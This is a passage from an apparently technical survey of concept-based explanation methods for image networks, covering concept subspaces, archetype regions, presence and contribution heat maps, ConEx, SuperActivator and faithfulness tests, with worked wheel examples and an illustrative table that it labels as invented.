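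This could suit orientation, because two dimensions cover the whole circle in the earlier example of a turning object. A tester can also plot the length of the component in the concept's subspace at each position to see where in the image the concept is present.

In a network's last hidden layer, the subspaces also divide up the class score. The method adds one further subspace for everything that the concepts leave out and splits each activation $\phi$ into components $\phi^l$, one for each subspace. If $w$ is the class's weight vector, then

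$$\phi\cdot w=\sum_l \phi^l\cdot w .$$

The contributions therefore add up to the class score, apart from a constant. Vielhaben and colleagues call this property completeness and argue that it ties the concepts to the network's actual reasoning.

Completeness alone is weak evidence for that, because the equation holds for any set of subspaces that together span the space without overlapping, including random ones. The split also depends on which other concepts are in the set. For example, if the activation is (1, 1), a concept along channel 1 has the component (1, 0) when the other concept lies along channel 2. If the other concept lies along (1, 1) instead, it accounts for the whole activation, and the first concept's component is zero.

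A more informative measure is how much of the prediction the concepts explain without the leftover subspace. Vielhaben and colleagues report needing far fewer subspaces than single directions to explain the same share. But counting concepts favours subspaces, because five ten-dimensional subspaces use as many axes as fifty directions.

A subspace with more dimensions also captures more of the activations unrelated to the concept. In a layer with 512 channels, a random vector typically keeps about 4 per cent of its length when projected onto one direction, 20 per cent in a subspace with 20 dimensions and 44 per cent in one with 100. The subspace needs enough varied examples to determine every axis. It has no positive direction, so a tester can't take a step "towards" the concept. Because the method starts from clusters and not labels, someone also has to decide whether a subspace represents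 wheels, tyres or everything round.

### Convex regions in DINOv2

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) began by assuming that directions are the right basic unit, an assumption they go on to question in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. Using 1.4 million ImageNet images, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The dictionary had 32,000 directions, of which at most eight could be active for any one token. The autoencoder explained over 88 per cent of the variation in DINOv2's activations, so a linear description works well for most of the signal.

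Some of the geometry fitted this description less well. Training moved the dictionary's directions into related groups and away from being as close to perpendicular as possible, which would be ideal if features were independent. Tokens from one image also formed a smooth, connected set with few dimensions, even after the researchers removed the part that encodes position.

They propose that a token is a sum of mixtures. Each mixture combines a few typical cases, or archetypes, such as a rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures. In symbols,

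$$x=\sum_i\sum_j\lambda_{ij}\,a_{ij},\qquad \lambda_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j\lambda_{ij}=1,$$

where $a_{ij}$ is archetype $j$ in group $i$. The possible mixtures within a group form a convex region with the archetypes at its corners, and adding the groups gives what mathematicians call a Minkowski sum. A concept is then a part of such a region near one or more archetypes.

The proposal has some basis in how transformers work. Each attention head computes a weighted average of vectors from other tokens, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1, and the layer sums the heads' outputs. But the layer adds this sum to the token's previous value, and further processing transforms the result, so the final activations need not keep the same form.

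The observed geometry is compatible with the proposal, but other explanations fit it too. Neighbouring patches of a photograph often show similar things, which could also make their tokens form a smooth set. And any finite collection of activations fits inside some convex region if the region has enough corners, so the proposal is specific only if a small number of archetypes is enough and the same ones recur across images.

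If this hypothesis is right, wheels of different sizes could be mixtures of a few archetypes, with no gap between near and distant wheels. That would explain why the boundaries between clusters depend on where the researcher cuts. It would also limit how far a concept direction stays meaningful. The highest score along a direction always counts as the clearest example, but if the concept is a bounded region, an activation far beyond the most typical wheel no longer represents a wheel. A tester who strengthens the concept by repeatedly adding its direction would eventually produce an activation that no photograph would.

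## What a concept attribution map can and cannot show

There are two kinds of heat map built on concept directions. A presence map shows each image position's score along the direction, as in the concept localisation maps of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues. A contribution map shows how much the concept at each position changes one of the network's outputs, which is the aim of global-to-local concept attribution.

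The difference is easiest to see in a network that averages its last activation map over $P$ positions and multiplies the average by a weight vector $w$ for each class. Suppose a wheel adds $\alpha_p s$ to the activation at position $p$, where $s$ is a fixed direction and $\alpha_p$ is the strength of the wheel's signal there. Its contribution to the class score is then

$$\frac{\alpha_p\,(w\cdot s)}{P}.$$

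A presence map should show $\alpha_p$. If $w\cdot s$ is zero, perhaps because the class "chair" doesn't depend on castors, a correct presence map highlights the castors and a correct contribution map is blank.

### A blank map on a visible wheel

A contribution map can be blank on a clearly visible wheel for at least four reasons. The layer may lack information about the wheel, the concept direction may not detect it, the network may not use that information for this output, or the wheel's contribution may cancel out when the map is calculated. Each reason needs a different test, and one wheel is rarely enough for any of them, so a tester should collect other wheels with the same size, angle and surroundings.

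**The layer lacks the information.** One can test this by training a flexible classifier, such as one with a curved boundary, to separate the layer's activations at these wheels from those at similar positions without wheels. If the classifier does no better than chance on new images, but one trained the same way on an earlier layer succeeds, the information is probably missing. The comparison with an earlier layer matters because a classifier can also fail when it has too few training examples.

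**The direction misses this kind of wheel.** The flexible classifier detects these wheels, but they score no higher along the direction than the background. A new direction fitted only to these wheels may capture them. If it does, the blank area in the original map is evidence about the original direction, not the network.

**The network does not use the wheel for this output.** In this case the direction captures the wheel, but replacing the wheel with plausible background leaves the class score unchanged. A tester can also change the concept inside the network. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) adds a little of a concept to the hidden representation, or removes the concept from it, and measures how the output responds. This test only works once the tester has confirmed that the direction captures the wheel, because removing the concept along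 a direction that misses the wheel would change very little. A network may also recognise a bicycle from either wheel, in which case the tester has to remove both to see an effect.

A concept attribution map can be blank at a wheel that affects the class score, because positive and negative relevance can cancel when projected onto the concept direction. For example, if the relevance at the wheel is 0.6 in one channel and −0.2 in another, the wheel adds 0.4 to the class score, but projecting the relevance onto the direction (1, 3) gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Cancellation may be the cause if the direction captures the wheel and removing the wheel changes the class score, but the map shows nothing. Plotting the positive and negative parts separately at the concept's layer shows whether they cancel in the projection. If the map at that layer is not blank, the relevance is lost as it is propagated back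 to the pixels, and a different propagation rule may avoid this.

### A map that lights up beside the wheel

If the map for "wheel" highlights the road next to the wheel, the tester can change the wheel and the road separately.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Activations over the road contain information about the wheel | Remove the wheel and keep the road | The presence map goes dark over the road |
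| The direction responds to roads | Remove the wheel and keep the road | The presence map stays bright over the road |
| The network uses the road for this output | Replace the road and keep the wheel | The class score changes |
| Propagation to the pixels moves the relevance | Compare the map at the concept's layer with the pixel map | Only the pixel map highlights the road |

A network's activations for a patch of road can contain information about a wheel elsewhere in the image, because each position in a convolutional layer draws on a window of pixels and attention in a transformer passes information between distant patches. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* accounts for this by taking its non-concept tokens only from images that don't contain the concept.

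Several of these causes can occur together. For example, if the direction responds to roads and the network also uses roads, the contribution map correctly shows what the network relied on but labels it as the wrong concept.

### Separate directions for reading and writing a concept

The formula at the start of this section needs a way to read $\alpha_p$ from the activation, and the direction $s$ that the concept adds to it. Concept Contribution Maps, which *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* introduced in September 2025, take these from that study's decoding (reading) and encoding (writing) directions. The contribution of concept $i$ at position $p$ to class $c$ is

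$$(w_c\cdot s_i)\,\bigl(\alpha_{p,i}-\alpha^0_{p,i}\bigr),$$

up to a constant factor. The first bracket is the same for every image. The second is the amount of the concept read at that position, minus the amount in an artificial baseline for which all the concept detectors are undecided.

The method finds both directions without labels. It groups activation vectors from Broden images into clusters, each with a linear detector that supplies the reading direction. It then estimates the writing direction from how the activations covary with the detector's score. Training also encourages each reading direction to be perpendicular to the other concepts' writing directions, so that a road should add little to the score for "wheel". Finally, Network Dissection names each detector.

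This design deals well with the distractors that pull classifier weights away from a concept's signal, but it does not correct uneven capture, so the maps have that problem too. In ResNet18, about 82 per cent of the patches that a detector marked showed its concept, but on average the detectors found only about 20 per cent of their concepts' patches. In VGG16, the figures were about 61 and 17 per cent. Low recall could mean that a detector finds a small part of every wheel, or that it finds some wheels completely and misses the others. The published averages do not show which.

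When the detector misses a wheel, the wheel's score is below the decision threshold, so the second bracket should be negative, as it is for background. If wheels count in favour of "bicycle", the missed wheel would then appear in the map as evidence against a bicycle.

The writing direction can't correct this, because the method estimates it only from patches that the detector has accepted. One of the study's main tests has the same limitation. The researchers took images in which a detector had found its concept, altered them to raise the detector's score, and recorded how the activations moved. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet, about 90 per cent of the writing directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with this movement. That is good evidence that the two directions belong together for instances the detector finds, but the test doesn't include the instances it misses.

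Several detectors can receive the same name, and together they might cover more of a concept if each found a different kind of instance. With 512 pairs in ResNet18, 128 detectors shared 66 object names, but the 11 detectors named after parts, the category that includes wheels, all had different names. The study does not report whether detectors that share a name divide the concept by size, angle or surroundings. Measuring the recall of their summed maps for each group would show whether some detectors find instances that others miss.

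### Directions from segmented regions

*ConEx* is designed to keep the background out of the concept direction from the start. A language model proposes visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model looks for them in the images. For each attribute it keeps, ConEx takes 100 segments that show it and 100 that show other attributes. The direction is the difference between the two groups' mean activations. For convolutional networks, ConEx masks everything outside the segment at every layer, so surrounding pixels have little influence.

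The presence map is the score at each position, with negative values set to zero, divided by the score of the average positive segment and capped at 1. ConEx then multiplies this map by the relevance from layer-wise relevance propagation:

$$C_p=M_p\sum_k \max(0,v_k)\,R_{pk},\qquad M_p=\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\,v\cdot a_p)}{n}\right),$$

where $R_{pk}$ is the relevance of channel $k$ at position $p$ and $n$ is the score of the average segment.

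Because $n$ is one number for the whole concept, dividing by it makes different concepts comparable but doesn't correct for an instance that the direction captures weakly. The cap evens out differences only among instances that score above $n$. In the earlier example with small wheels, the pattern CAV gave a large wheel a score of 6.6 and a small one −0.4. ConEx would set the small wheel's presence to zero, so its contribution would also be zero, however much the network relied on it. A tester therefore can't tell from a blank area in a ConEx contribution map whether the direction missed a wheel or the network ignored it, unless they also look at the relevance before the multiplication.

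Segments seem to give purer directions than whole images. The average cosine similarity between a direction and new segments of its concept was 0.68 when ConEx fitted the direction to segments and 0.59 when it used full images. But the test segments were masked like the training segments, which favours the directions fitted to segments. The published averages also don't separate segments by size, angle or surroundings, so they could hide differences in how well a direction captures its concept across these conditions.

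ConEx may also retain the size bias of earlier methods. For convolutional networks, it appears to average over the whole grid, including masked positions, so a large segment would shift the mean more than a small one. For transformers, it averages only the patches in the segment, which gives every segment equal weight, but it doesn't produce local maps.

ConEx did well in tests that delete or insert pixels in the order given by its map. On ImageNet with ResNet50, it scored 8.5 for deletion (lower is better), compared with 9.5 for the next best method, and 59.1 for insertion (higher is better), compared with 58.0. But the map in these tests combines all the concepts of a class, so the scores are weak evidence about the map for any one concept. ConEx sets each concept's weight by blanking out the positions where the concept's presence is above average and measuring how far the class probability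 falls. If the direction for a wheel concept misses a wheel, that wheel stays in the image and the weight does not include its effect.

A more specific test used FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic birds from which researchers can remove single parts. For each bird, the test compared the importance the map gave to each part (beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail) with the fall in the class score when that part was removed. ConEx scored highest of the methods compared, with 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 means no relationship. This corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.28.

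### Relying on the strongest tokens

The SuperActivator study, from December 2025, works with the fact that a concept direction picks out some of a concept's tokens and misses others, instead of trying to prevent it. In one set of concept directions for a Llama vision-language model, at most about 40 per cent of the tokens on a concept scored above the 98th percentile of non-concept tokens, even in the best layers. Most images with the concept had at least one token that high, but this alone is weak evidence, because an image of 256 tokens without the concept would have about five on average. The researchers therefore used validation images to set a separate threshold for each concept, and counted the concept as present if any token exceeded it.

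With the Llama model, this rule raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on three image datasets.

| Dataset | Average over all tokens | Best alternative tested | Highest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Pascal | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5 to 10 per cent of the concept's tokens exceeded the threshold. Lowering the threshold to capture more of these tokens also captured too many that didn't belong to the concept.

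The researchers explain the strong tokens by how attention works. Suppose an attention head both looks for a concept and writes it back into the tokens. They prove that the difference $\Delta$ between two tokens' concept scores then grows from one layer to the next as

$$\Delta_{\text{next}}=(1+\lambda\gamma V)\,\Delta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ measure how strongly the head reads and writes the concept, and $V$ is an attention-weighted variance of the scores. If the scores are skewed towards high values, gaps among the highest tokens grow fastest. After many layers the relative differences shrink again, but real networks seem to end before that happens. The proof covers a simplified head. The researchers found heads with the required alignment for every concept and model they studied, and disabling them reduced the gaps more than disabling random heads did.

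Using the highest token means an object no longer has to score highly everywhere to be found, but small objects are still at a disadvantage. Suppose each token on a car has a 10 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others. A near car that covers 40 tokens then has a 99 per cent chance of having at least one token above the threshold, while a distant car that covers two tokens has only a 19 per cent chance. The mechanism could even widen the gap, since a distant car whose tokens start with lower scores would fall further behind a near car in the same image. The F1 scores don't show this, because one near car is enough to count the whole image as correct.

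The study also used the strong tokens to improve heat maps, by averaging those in each image and explaining similarity to that average instead of to the global concept vector. For the Llama model on COCO, the resulting maps matched the labelled regions at least as well as those made with the global vector, with all nine attribution methods tested. A local target can suit an unusual instance much better than a global direction, provided the instance has a strong token. If only the near car in an image has one, the target will resemble that car. The comparison also left out images without any strong tokens, where the direction is most likely to have missed the concept. The maps are presence maps, because they explain similarity to a concept and not the model's answer.

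### Passing a removal test with partial coverage

Most of these methods rely on removal tests for evidence that their maps are faithful. A map can pass such a test even if its direction covers only part of the concept. Suppose an image of a bicycle has a class score of 10. The rear wheel, seen from the side, contributes 4 points, and the front wheel, turned towards the camera, contributes 1. If the map highlights only the rear wheel, removing the highlighted pixels lowers the score to 6, while removing the same number of random pixels might lower it to 9.5. Removing both wheels would lower it to 5. The incomplete map does almost as well as a complete one because the test mainly measures whether a map includes the pixels with the largest effect on the score. If few images show turned wheels, averaging over images makes the omission even harder to detect.

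Kumar and Ahuja's *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025), published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, makes two other objections to removal tests. Painting a region grey may not remove the concept completely, or may damage other concepts. It also produces images unlike any in the training data, on which the network can behave unpredictably. ConEx's researchers tried noise, blur and patches from other images as well as black, and the differences between methods changed by less than 2 per cent. The ranking of the methods therefore doesn't seem to depend on the filling, but none of these fillings would reveal partial coverage.

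Kumar and Ahuja propose testing whether an explanation can reproduce the network's output. They multiply each concept's score in the image by the importance that the explanation gives it, and add up the results:

$$\hat y_c=\sum_k \beta_{c,k}\,z_{c,k},$$

where $z_{c,k}$ is the score of concept $k$ for class $c$ and $\beta_{c,k}$ its importance. After converting these sums to probabilities, they compare them with the network's own probabilities for all classes. The error is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the two have nothing in common.

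They first checked the measure on a ResNet50 fine-tuned to classify objects. Using the last layer's own weights as the explanation gave an error of 0. Randomising only the importances raised the error to 0.86, and randomising the concepts too raised it to 0.88. An older measure ignores the importances, so it still gave a perfect score after they were randomised.

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods that discover concepts without labels, using five concepts per class. A sparse autoencoder had the lowest error, at 0.20. The subspace method of Vielhaben and colleagues had an error of 0.43, and a later version had an error of 0.38. Three methods had errors between 0.88 and 0.93, no better than the random explanation. The subspace explanations picked the same class as the network for over 99 per cent of images, so an explanation can match the network's top class and still have large errors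 elsewhere.

Despite these results, some maps from these methods may still be right for the class they explain. Most of the methods find a class's concepts only in images of that class, while the measure also applies them to images of other classes. The measure works only on the final layer, so it could not be used on the middle layers where Motzkus and colleagues sorted their wheels. Like accuracy, it is an average that hides rare failures, so researchers would need to report the error separately for images with small or turned wheels.

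### Checking a direction before using its maps

The following procedure is an inference from the evidence on fitting, capture and attribution. Apparently nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Set aside labelled wheels that played no part in the fit, and group them by size, orientation and surroundings. Groups should differ in one property at a time where possible.
2. Set one threshold on separate images so that, say, 5 per cent of non-wheel activations exceed it. Report the share of wheels captured in each group.
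3. Refit the direction with equal weight on every group, set the threshold again, and repeat the measurement.
4. Fit a separate direction to each group and count a wheel as captured if any of them finds it. Raise the thresholds until only 5 per cent of non-wheel activations exceed any of them. Otherwise five directions, each with its own 5 per cent of false alarms, could together produce up to 25 per cent.

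The numbers in this example are invented. "Standard" wheels are large, seen from the side, and on a road. Every other group differs from them in one respect.

| Group | Wheels tested | Original direction | Balanced refit | Five directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,600 | 96% | 94% | 95% |
| Small | 100 | 52% | 85% | 86% |
| Tiny | 100 | 12% | 15% | 16% |
| Seen from the front | 100 | 40% | 43% | 88% |
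| Away from roads | 100 | 45% | 90% | 91% |

The original direction captures 84 per cent of all wheels, which looks acceptable, but capture is low for some groups. Refitting the direction fixes this for small wheels and for wheels away from roads, so the probe set caused their low capture. Wheels seen from the front need their own direction, which suggests that the network represents them separately, although a different way of fitting a single direction might still work. None of the directions captures tiny wheels, and the next step is to try a flexible classifier on them and examine earlier layers. With 100 wheels in a group, differences of one or two points are too small to interpret.

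A blank map is worth interpreting only then, because with the original direction, six in ten wheels seen from the front would fall below the threshold even if the detector relied on all of them.
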